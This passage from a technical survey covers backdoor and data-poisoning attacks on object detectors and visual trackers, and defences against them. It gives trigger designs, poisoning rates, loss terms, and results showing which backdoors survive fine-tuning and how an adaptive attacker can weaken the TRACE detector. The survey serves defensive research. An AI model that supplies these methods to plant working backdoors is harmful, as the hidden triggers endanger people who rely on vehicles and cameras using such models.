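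A tracker would also use the frames that seem to have been left out of the ASR. Someone who walks in with their back to the camera is detected normally, so the tracker confirms a track. When they turn and the bear comes into view, the track ends about half a second later, but the system has already recorded a person entering. In the clip filmed entirely from behind, the detector found the wearer in nearly every frame, so a tracker would probably have followed them for the full 11 seconds.

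Researchers could find out by applying several trackers to the videos and publishing the length of each run of misses. The clips last 22 seconds at most, so this would not test whether a system recognises someone who reappears minutes later.

When the detector relabels the person in Zhao and colleagues' umbrella videos, a tracker that links boxes only within one class would lose the "person" and start a new track for a "stop sign" moving at walking pace. Software could easily flag that motion as impossible.

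*Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning* (Zhang and Lang, 2026) is the closest work. It describes a data-poisoning attack that makes multi-object trackers miss objects carrying the trigger. Zhang and Lang report large drops in performance both for trackers that link a detector's boxes and for trackers that detect and link in one model. Their method chooses which frames to poison by analysing the motion between them, and computes a different trigger for each sample. Because the trigger changes with the image, it suits edited video much better than a printed shirt.

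Attacks on clean trackers have gone further. *PapMOT* uses printed adversarial patches and describes earlier attacks on multi-object trackers as purely digital. *BankTweak* (2024) leaves the objects' positions alone and corrupts the stored appearance features that some trackers use to recognise people. The tracker therefore keeps confusing identities after the attack stops, which a count of missed boxes would not show.

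### A backdoor in the tracker itself

*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) attacks Siamese trackers, which pass two crops through the same network. One crop, the template, shows the target in the first frame. The other, the search region, is a larger area of the current frame around the target's last known position. The tracker compares their features and puts its box where they match best.

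Li and colleagues first tried adding a trigger to some training frames and swapping the "target" and "background" labels of the candidate boxes. This worked on SiamFC, an early tracker, but barely affected the newer SiamFC++. SiamFC++ still produced nearly the same features with and without the trigger, so the altered labels changed only the part that classifies boxes, and the part that positions them still worked.

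Their Few-Shot Backdoor Attack changes the features directly. It needs control over training, because it adds this term:

L = ‖b(x) − b(x′)‖₁ + ‖b(z) − b(z′)‖₁

Here z is the template, x is the search region, and z′ and x′ are the same crops with the trigger. The function b gives the network's features, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences between two sets of features. Training alternates between increasing L and reducing the ordinary tracking loss on clean images. The tracker learns to follow clean objects as usual, but adding the trigger to any object moves its features far from their clean values. The attack uses no class labels, so the trigger can work on objects absent from the training data.

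The researchers added a black-and-white square covering 1% of the search area to 10% of the training samples. The table shows results on OTB100, a set of 100 test videos. AUC is a score out of 100 for how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones.

| Tracker | No backdoor, clean video | Backdoor, clean video | Backdoor, trigger in first frame only | Backdoor, trigger in first 10% of frames |
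|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 58.9 | 57.8 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| SiamRPN++ | 63.2 | 55.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| SiamFC++ | 64.1 | 62.7 | 18.8 | 10.7 |

The trigger lowered a clean tracker's score by less than five points. On LaSOT, whose videos average about 2,500 frames, a trigger in the first frame cut the backdoored SiamFC++'s score from 49.3 to 16.4.

A trigger in the first frame also affects later frames, because these trackers take their template from the first frame and never update it. They therefore compare every later frame with a template that contains the trigger. Errors also compound, because each search region is centred on the previous prediction. Once the box has drifted off the object, the tracker searches in the wrong place.

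Li and colleagues checked their explanation by varying the share of poisoned samples for SiamFC. L rose from 0.39 without poisoning to 8.46 at 10%. Over the same range, precision (a score for how closely the tracker finds the target's centre) fell from 72.4% to 11.1% with a trigger in the first frame. Most of the fall came between 2% and 6%.

For the physical test, they printed the trigger, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed each with a smartphone. The backdoored SiamFC++ drew boxes much smaller than either target, and by the end of the iPad video it was following the wrong object. They reported no success rates for these two demonstrations. A printed trigger normally stays on its target, so the videos are also weak evidence that a trigger would work if it appeared only once.

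### Poisoning the background

An attacker can also backdoor a tracker by poisoning its training data, without touching the training code. *BadTrack* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) does this by putting the trigger beside the target instead of on it. During training, a tracker treats the target as a positive example and the rest of the search region as negative examples. A trigger beside the target therefore appears almost only in negative examples, and the network learns to associate it with background. When the attacker later puts the trigger on the target, the tracker tends to reject the target as background. The patches that Cheng and colleagues placed on bare walls exploit detectors in the same way.

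If the annotations are correct, the trigger must be inside the search region but off the target, because training crops away anything outside the region and a trigger on the target would become a feature of the target. Huang and colleagues also tried false annotations, placing the trigger on the target and moving the box away from it. They poisoned 10% of the frames and scaled the trigger to the target, so for a person 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the patch would be about 21 pixels across. The table gives AUC on LaSOT.

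| Tracker | Annotations | No backdoor, clean video | Backdoor, clean video | Backdoor, triggered video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Correct | 47.9 | 49.3 | 19.5 |
| SiamRPN++ | Box moved | 47.9 | 46.9 | 7.2 |
| OSTrack | Correct | 68.1 | 68.9 | 17.5 |
| OSTrack | Box moved | 68.1 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| DiMP | Correct | 55.3 | 54.4 | 49.6 |

Moving the box had no effect on OSTrack, a transformer tracker. Huang and colleagues attribute this to OSTrack learning from patches across the whole search region. DiMP takes several frames at once and does not divide them into a small template and a larger search region, so the trick has little to exploit.

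Huang and colleagues judge the moved-box version better overall than the Few-Shot attack. It did less harm on clean video, where the Few-Shot attack had lowered SiamRPN++'s score on LaSOT from 48.8 to 38.4. They call the two comparable on triggered video, where the score was 7.2 with the moved-box version and 5.6 with the Few-Shot attack. But the Few-Shot attack used triggers in only the first 10% of frames, while *BadTrack* had a trigger in every frame after the first. An attacker who can show the trigger only briefly would do better with the Few-Shot attack.

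When the trigger in *BadTrack* disappears, the tracker usually finds the target again if the target is still inside the search region. For SiamRPN++ and a person of 100 by 200 pixels, that region is about 590 pixels square. If the false box has kept its size and drifted 200 pixels sideways, the person is still inside the region, but at 400 pixels they are outside it and the tracker may never recover. The attack was much weaker when the trigger appeared in every second frame instead of every frame, so a shirt whose print keeps folding out of sight would probably lose much of its effect.

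The surroundings also matter. The tracker often switched to a similar object if one was nearby. When the background was plain, as with a kite in an empty sky, it usually stayed on the target, because the target with a trigger still resembled the template more than the background did. All the triggers in these tests were pasted.

### Steering the box

Some newer attacks let the attacker choose where the box goes. Huang and colleagues describe *TAT*, another 2023 attack, which makes a Siamese tracker follow the trigger instead of the target. It requires control over training.

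Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, controlled the size and path of the tracker's box using only poisoned data. On the GOT10K videos, SiamFC++ gave a size ratio of 0.73 at the setting meant to shrink the box and 1.78 at the setting meant to enlarge it, while a clean tracker stayed near 1.05 in both cases. The attack also bent the path of the box, but at the strongest setting the slope was 0.29 instead of the intended 0.4.

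When the annotations stayed correct, the attack's effect depended on how the attacker distributed the triggers. Triggers in random frames did not shrink the box (ratio 1.00), but triggers in every frame of selected videos did (ratio 0.73). This is likely because training pairs a template with a search region from the same video. Poisoning a tenth of all frames at random puts the trigger in both images of only about 1% of pairs, while poisoning every frame in a tenth of the videos puts it in both images of 10% of pairs.

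A slowly growing box could do more harm than a lost one. Software that estimates distance from box size would calculate that the car ahead was getting closer, and smooth growth looks more like real motion than a disappearance does.

Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2026) put optimised triggers on both the target and a chosen part of the background in *TSBA*, again with poisoned data alone. They report stronger effects than earlier attacks achieved, both on Siamese and transformer trackers and on trackers that use temporal information. This seems to weaken Huang and colleagues' suggestion that temporal information might help a tracker resist.

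## Can a backdoored detector be found or repaired?

Someone who receives a detector from a contractor or a model-sharing site can inspect the model before using it, check each incoming image for a trigger, or train the model further to try to remove the backdoor. All three types of defence exist for image classifiers, but few transfer well to detectors.

### Why defences for classifiers fall short

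STRIP, a run-time check for classifiers, blends other pictures into the input and measures how much the prediction varies. The prediction becomes uncertain for an ordinary photograph but stays the same if the image contains a trigger. Because a detector can predict many boxes, each with its own label, Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP by averaging the result over all the predicted boxes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed at least 30% of the poisoned images. Averaging may be part of the reason, because one triggered box hardly changes the average if the image also has 19 ordinary ones. A backdoor that makes objects disappear is even harder to catch this way, because the missing object may have no box to examine.

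Other defences search for a small trigger patch that makes a classifier assign every picture to the same class. With 80 classes, this takes about 80 searches. In a detector with as many classes, a trigger might make the model mistake any class for any other, which gives 6,320 combinations (80 × 79), and it might also hide objects of a class or create phantoms of them. The trigger can be on the object, beside it or at the far end of the image, so each search also has to cover many positions.

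Defences that clean the image can disable a backdoor but also make the detector less accurate. ZIP, a defence for classifiers, degrades the image to destroy the trigger and then regenerates it. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied ZIP to a YOLO detector with a misclassification backdoor. The ASR fell from 94.6% to 2.8%, but mAP was only 30.6%, against 52.8% for a clean detector. Blurring harms a detector more than a classifier because a detector must locate an object's edges as well as recognise the object.

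### Detector Cleanse: blending clean objects into each box

Chan and colleagues proposed a defence of their own, Detector Cleanse. For every box the detector predicts, the software blends in the contents of 100 clean annotated boxes, one at a time, and looks at the new class probabilities. It then calculates their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

H = −Σ p log p

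The sum runs over all classes. If "person" has a probability of 0.98 and one other class has 0.02, H is 0.10 (with natural logarithms). If the split is 0.8 to 0.2, H is 0.50.

When a dog or a chair is blended into an ordinary car, the detector becomes less confident that it is a car. A trigger that creates or relabels objects still makes the detector confidently predict "person", so the average entropy over the 100 blends stays low. A disappearance trigger weakens the correct class, so the entropy rises. Clean boxes had a mean entropy of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15. At the middle threshold, the software flags an image if any box's average entropy falls outside the range from 0.21 to 0.81, and it reports where that box is. It can therefore catch a hidden person only if the detector still outputs a weak box over them.

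The defender needs the class probabilities and a few clean objects, but not the model's weights. Chan and colleagues tested the defence on one detector, Faster R-CNN, using 500 clean PASCAL VOC images and 500 poisoned with pasted triggers for each of their four attack goals. At the middle threshold, its accuracy was 91.0% for phantom objects, 88.6% for regional misclassification, 87.3% for disappearance and 82.6% for global misclassification.

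The true error rates are twice those Chan and colleagues list. For phantom objects, they list 4.1% of poisoned images as missed and 4.9% of clean images as wrongly flagged. These figures and the accuracy of 91.0% add up to exactly 100%, as do the complete figures for the other goals, so the error rates must be shares of all 1,000 images. Half of the images were clean and half were poisoned, so the software missed about 8% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones.

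The threshold explains a rate of this size. It is two standard deviations from the middle of the range, so about 4.6% of clean boxes fall outside if clean entropies follow a normal distribution. An image with two boxes then has a 9% chance of a false alarm, and one with seven boxes has a 28% chance, so the method would probably raise far more false alarms in images of crowded streets.

Checking several frames would help. If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring five flagged frames in a row would raise a false alarm about once in 120,000 frames and still catch a phantom trigger within about seven frames. In real video, errors tend to persist across consecutive frames, so the improvement would be smaller.

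### TRACE: changing the surroundings

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, another run-time check. It performs two tests on each image, using only the detector's normal output and some pictures from the internet.

The first test blends 30 different backgrounds faintly into the image and records how much the detector's confidence in each detected object varies. Detectors rely partly on context, so a car that appears to be under water gets a lower or less stable score. A phantom caused by a trigger keeps nearly the same score on every background, because the detector has learned the trigger pattern independently of its surroundings.

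Stop signs are also stable because they all look alike, so they would cause false alarms. TRACE therefore compares each stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores it if the two are similar enough. A trigger that the detector calls a "person" looks nothing like the reference picture, so TRACE does not ignore it.

A hidden object has no confidence score to track, so the second test relies on the stop sign's stability. The software pastes small stop signs at random positions and checks whether the detector finds them. In a clean image, it finds them almost everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, it misses them because the trigger suppresses detections around it. If a pasted sign completely covers the trigger, the detector finds that sign, and the hidden object may reappear too.

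TRACE combines the results in one score:

score = σ(V_focus) − σ(V_context)

V_focus is the variation that the pasted signs cause, V_context is the variation of the most stable suspicious object across backgrounds, and σ again maps each value into the range from 0 to 1. The image is suspicious if the score exceeds a threshold.

The table gives the AUROC for YOLOv5 on COCO. This is the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

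| What the backdoor does | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a phantom object | 0.913 | 0.650 |
| Hides objects of one class | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Relabels the object with the trigger | 0.932 | 0.590 |
| Relabels every object | 0.924 | 0.608 |
| Hides objects of any class | 0.868 | 0.669 |
| Hides an object when two ordinary classes appear together | 0.817 | 0.662 |
| Blinds the whole detector | 0.968 | 0.730 |

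TRACE averaged 0.900 on COCO for YOLOv5, but only 0.849 for Faster R-CNN and 0.824 for DETR. It was usually weakest against triggers made of two ordinary objects, which keep their normal appearance and dependence on context. Four defences adapted from classifiers mostly averaged between 0.45 and 0.60, which is close to guessing.

### How well does Detector Cleanse hold up?

The retest in the table contradicts the original results for Detector Cleanse. The method's average AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.66 on every combination of detector and dataset with an available figure. Its F1 score averaged about 0.67, which a defender would get by flagging every image if half were poisoned.

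Part of the gap may come from the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues found no public code, so they rebuilt the method from its description and centred the accepted range on 0.55 instead of 0.51 (*Supplementary Material for “Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models”*). They also object that the method needs to know the attacker's goal in advance, because low entropy indicates one kind of attack and high entropy another. That seems too harsh, since Chan and colleagues used one range in all four settings and flagged boxes that fell above or below it.

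Zhao and colleagues say existing defences failed to expose their umbrella arrangement. Detector Cleanse can find little in it, because no single box contains a pattern that dominates whatever the software blends into that box.

TRACE has been tested once against an attacker who knows how it works. Zhang and colleagues added a term to the backdoor's training that made the detector respond alike to triggered and clean images in both of TRACE's tests, and varied the term's weight. At one setting, TRACE's AUROC for disappearance fell to 0.576, barely better than guessing, while the backdoor still hid objects 75.2% of the time. They conclude that the attacker has to sacrifice too much. But 75% is higher than the success rate of many physical triggers, and an attacker who controls training might well accept it.

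TRACE is also slow. It runs the detector about 80 extra times per image, for 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted signs. At the speeds measured for Detector Collapse on a fast graphics card, this takes 0.4 seconds with YOLOv5 and 6 seconds with Faster R-CNN, unless the software processes several versions of the image at once. That may be fine for reviewing stored footage but is too slow for a moving car.

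### Searching for the trigger: ODSCAN and Django

A defender who can see inside the model can try to reconstruct the trigger before using the detector. This is called trigger inversion. Starting from a random patch t, the software adjusts the patch to minimise

average loss(F(x + t), attacker's goal) + λ · size(t)

where F is the detector, x + t is a clean image with the patch on it, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The software adjusts the patch by gradient descent, the same method that trains a network, but it leaves the network's weights alone. If a tiny patch turns nearly every car into a "person", the model is suspect.

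Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024) apply this to detectors. According to Zhang and colleagues, both need the model's weights and training data. ODSCAN narrows the huge search by assuming that the trigger is near its victim and changes one particular class into another. It also assumes a single-colour patch and adjusts the colour during the search.

The designers of both methods took part in TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but much less effective on large models. This assessment covers classifiers and language models as well as detectors.

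Reese and colleagues also found that honestly trained models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A search for triggers can find these too, so a positive result does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. The difference may not matter much to an operator, since an attacker can exploit either.

ODSCAN's assumptions limit what it can find. Wang and colleagues ran it on models with the two Detector Collapse backdoors, SPONGE and BLINDING, and on models with global misclassification. It classified every model as clean, which gave 50% accuracy because half the models in each test were clean. The attacks do not fit its assumptions because SPONGE has no particular false class, BLINDING and global misclassification have no particular victim class, and a chessboard trigger is not a single colour. Extending the search from 30 to 100 steps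 did not help.

Wang and colleagues then tried backdoors that create, relabel or hide individual objects, which are closer to the kind ODSCAN was built to detect. ODSCAN's average AUROC was 0.58 over 18 settings that included these backdoors. They ran it with its published settings and without specifying the trigger's size, shape or style. It might do better if the defender already suspected a particular kind of trigger, such as a plain sticker.

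### Counting classes before NMS

Wang and colleagues' own method, DistScan, checks a detector without looking for a trigger. It takes the detector's raw predictions on clean images, before NMS removes most of them, and compares the proportion of each class with its proportion in the training data.

Poisoning can distort these proportions even when no trigger is in view. Suppose 60% of the annotated objects are people, 30% are cars and 10% are buses. If an attacker relabels every object as a "person" in 30% of the images, the detector trains on 72% people, 21% cars and 7% buses. If some of that bias carries over to clean images, the detector will predict too many people.

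DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the two sets of proportions, and the divergence is zero if they match. In the example, a detector that fully adopted the attacker's proportions would score 0.008. A clean detector that predicted 58% people, 32% cars and 10% buses would score about 0.00025, about 30 times lower.

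To use DistScan, the defender needs the raw predictions, a few hundred clean images and the class counts of the training data, but not the model's weights. In the main test, which covered YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, DistScan correctly classified 97.0% of models on average, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00. Over the 18 additional settings, which also included YOLOv8 and DETR, the average AUROC was 0.87.

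The 97% is optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, raising the minimum confidence for counting a prediction from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. Using whole photographs instead of cropped objects lowered it to 68.5%. A buyer with a new detector design would need several clean models of the same design to find suitable settings.

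The method's design implies two further weaknesses that the tests do not cover. A dishonest supplier might publish false class counts that match the backdoored model's predictions. A backdoor planted with very little data, such as the 20 images used in *TransCAB*, would change the proportions far less than a global relabelling attack.

### What survives fine-tuning

When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned their COCO detectors on clean PASCAL VOC images, the relabelling backdoors weakened, but the phantom and disappearance backdoors mostly survived. The table shows the ASR, including a column for detectors they poisoned directly on PASCAL VOC.

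| Goal | Detector | Poisoned on COCO, tested on COCO | After clean fine-tuning, tested on VOC | Poisoned on VOC, tested on VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom objects | Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| Phantom objects | YOLOv3 | 95.8% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 80.0% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| Disappearance | YOLOv3 | 57.4% | 50.9% | 55.3% |
| Regional misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 62.8% | 18.1% | 88.2% |
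| Regional misclassification | YOLOv3 | 59.4% | 17.6% | 75.7% |
| Global misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 47.4% | 13.9% | 61.5% |
| Global misclassification | YOLOv3 | 48.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because they use the same kind of test images. After fine-tuning, the disappearance attack's success rate was within five points of its rate on a detector poisoned on PASCAL VOC itself. The apparent 17-point loss for Faster R-CNN is therefore probably due more to the change of test images than to any repair. The relabelling attack did weaken after fine-tuning.

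Clean training images rarely contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them may do little to change how the network responds to it. More data does not necessarily help, as Cheng and colleagues' patches still worked after fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images. Ma and colleagues' shirt backdoor in CenterNet still had an attack success rate of 78% after fine-tuning.

Dunnett and colleagues tested two repairs against *BadDet+*: ordinary fine-tuning and FT-SAM, a variant that looks for weights that still work well after small changes. The backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning on 50 to 100 clean images. Using so few images is a weak repair attempt, although a small buyer may have no more. They did not test pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate, because existing versions suit convolutional classifiers and would need rebuilding for transformer detectors.

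### Repairing a two-stage detector

According to Dunnett and colleagues, only one method for removing backdoors, published by Zhang, Liang and Li in 2024, was designed for detectors. It compares the outputs of a two-stage detector's proposal and classification stages. If a backdoor affects mainly one stage, the outputs will differ for the same region. A large average difference marks the model as backdoored and helps the defender work out which stage to repair.

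The repair needs only clean images, but it requires access to the model's internals and does not work on YOLO or DETR, which have no separate proposal stage. It also assumes that the attacker has not corrupted both parts of the detector, as Detector Collapse does. When Wang and colleagues used the disagreement between the two parts to detect backdoors in Faster R-CNN, the AUROC for global misclassification was 0.91 on PASCAL VOC but 0.40 on COCO.

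For SPONGE, the AUROC was 0.00 on both datasets, meaning that every clean model showed more disagreement than every backdoored one. A defender who also flagged unusually low disagreement might therefore have caught these models. These results cover only detection, so they do not show how well the repair works.

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because, even after a successful repair, defenders cannot be sure that no trace of the backdoor remains.

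### Cleaning the image: ODPure

ODPure tries to remove the trigger from each image and leaves the model unchanged. It needs no weights, training data or knowledge of the attack. It makes 45 damaged versions of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and noise, at three strengths. A pretrained image generator then restores each version, and the detector processes all 45 restored images.

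The idea is that real objects survive most kinds of damage about equally well, while a trigger survives some and not others. The software groups boxes of the same class that lie close together, discards groups with fewer than ten boxes, and keeps the box with the highest confidence from each remaining group. A hidden person therefore has to reappear in only about ten of the 45 versions to be detected, and a phantom that appears in fewer than ten is discarded.

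Zeng and colleagues tested YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and PASCAL VOC. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) without and with ODPure, averaged over the four combinations of detector and dataset.

| Trigger | Relabelling | Disappearance | Phantom objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 92.2% → 9.3% | 86.9% → 23.3% | 89.7% → 0.0% |
| Picture of a Poké Ball | 94.2% → 33.0% | 83.0% → 25.1% | 98.5% → 15.8% |
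| Plain white square | 90.8% → 64.7% | 75.9% → 40.8% | 86.8% → 49.5% |

Zeng and colleagues write that ODPure reduces the white square's ASR by over 60%, but the largest reduction in their supplement is 56%, and the reductions for relabelling are 22% to 35%. They explain that a plain square has little texture for the damage to destroy, and the generator may treat what is left as part of the scene. This is a serious gap for physical triggers, because the yellow Post-it in *BadNets* and the blue notes on traffic signs were also plain squares.

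Relabelling may also withstand ODPure better because the software groups each class separately. If the false label "person" appears in 15 versions and the true label "car" in 30, ODPure keeps both. With the white square as the trigger, ODPure raised YOLOv5's mAP on triggered COCO images from 4.5% to 44.6% by recovering many of the true labels, but the false label still appeared 62.3% of the time.

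ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a graphics card, almost all of it for restoration. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres in that time, so Zeng and colleagues suggest using it for offline audits and for cleaning datasets. A lighter variant, with only one kind of blur and no voting between kinds of damage, may be nearly as good. Its disappearance ASR on COCO was 30.0%, compared with 25.4% for the full method. If running time is proportional to the number of versions of the image processed, the lighter variant would take about a third of a second.

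### Would they work on a printed trigger?

The tests of Detector Cleanse, TRACE, DistScan and ODPure all used triggers in image files. Zeng and colleagues call the Poké Ball a "physical-world" trigger, but they added it to each image as a picture 15 pixels wide.

Some of these checks could be less reliable when a camera films a physical trigger. TRACE looks for a phantom whose confidence hardly changes, but a printed patch seen at an angle or in poor light may produce a confidence as unstable as a real object's. Its second test works best when a pasted stop sign can cover the whole trigger, which is easy for a small sticker but not for a T-shirt. DistScan should transfer more easily to physical triggers because it uses only clean images and doesn't need to recognise the trigger. However, its results come from models trained on pasted triggers, and a backdoor trained on filmed ones might shift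 the class proportions less.

Researchers could test defences on the published videos of the bear shirt and of the *DriveByFlyBy* traffic signs. They could train detectors on the shirt frames, run each defence on the videos, and count how many of the wearer's frames it flags. They could then measure how often the same defence raises a false alarm on the clip in which the bear is out of view and on the clips of similar blue shirts.
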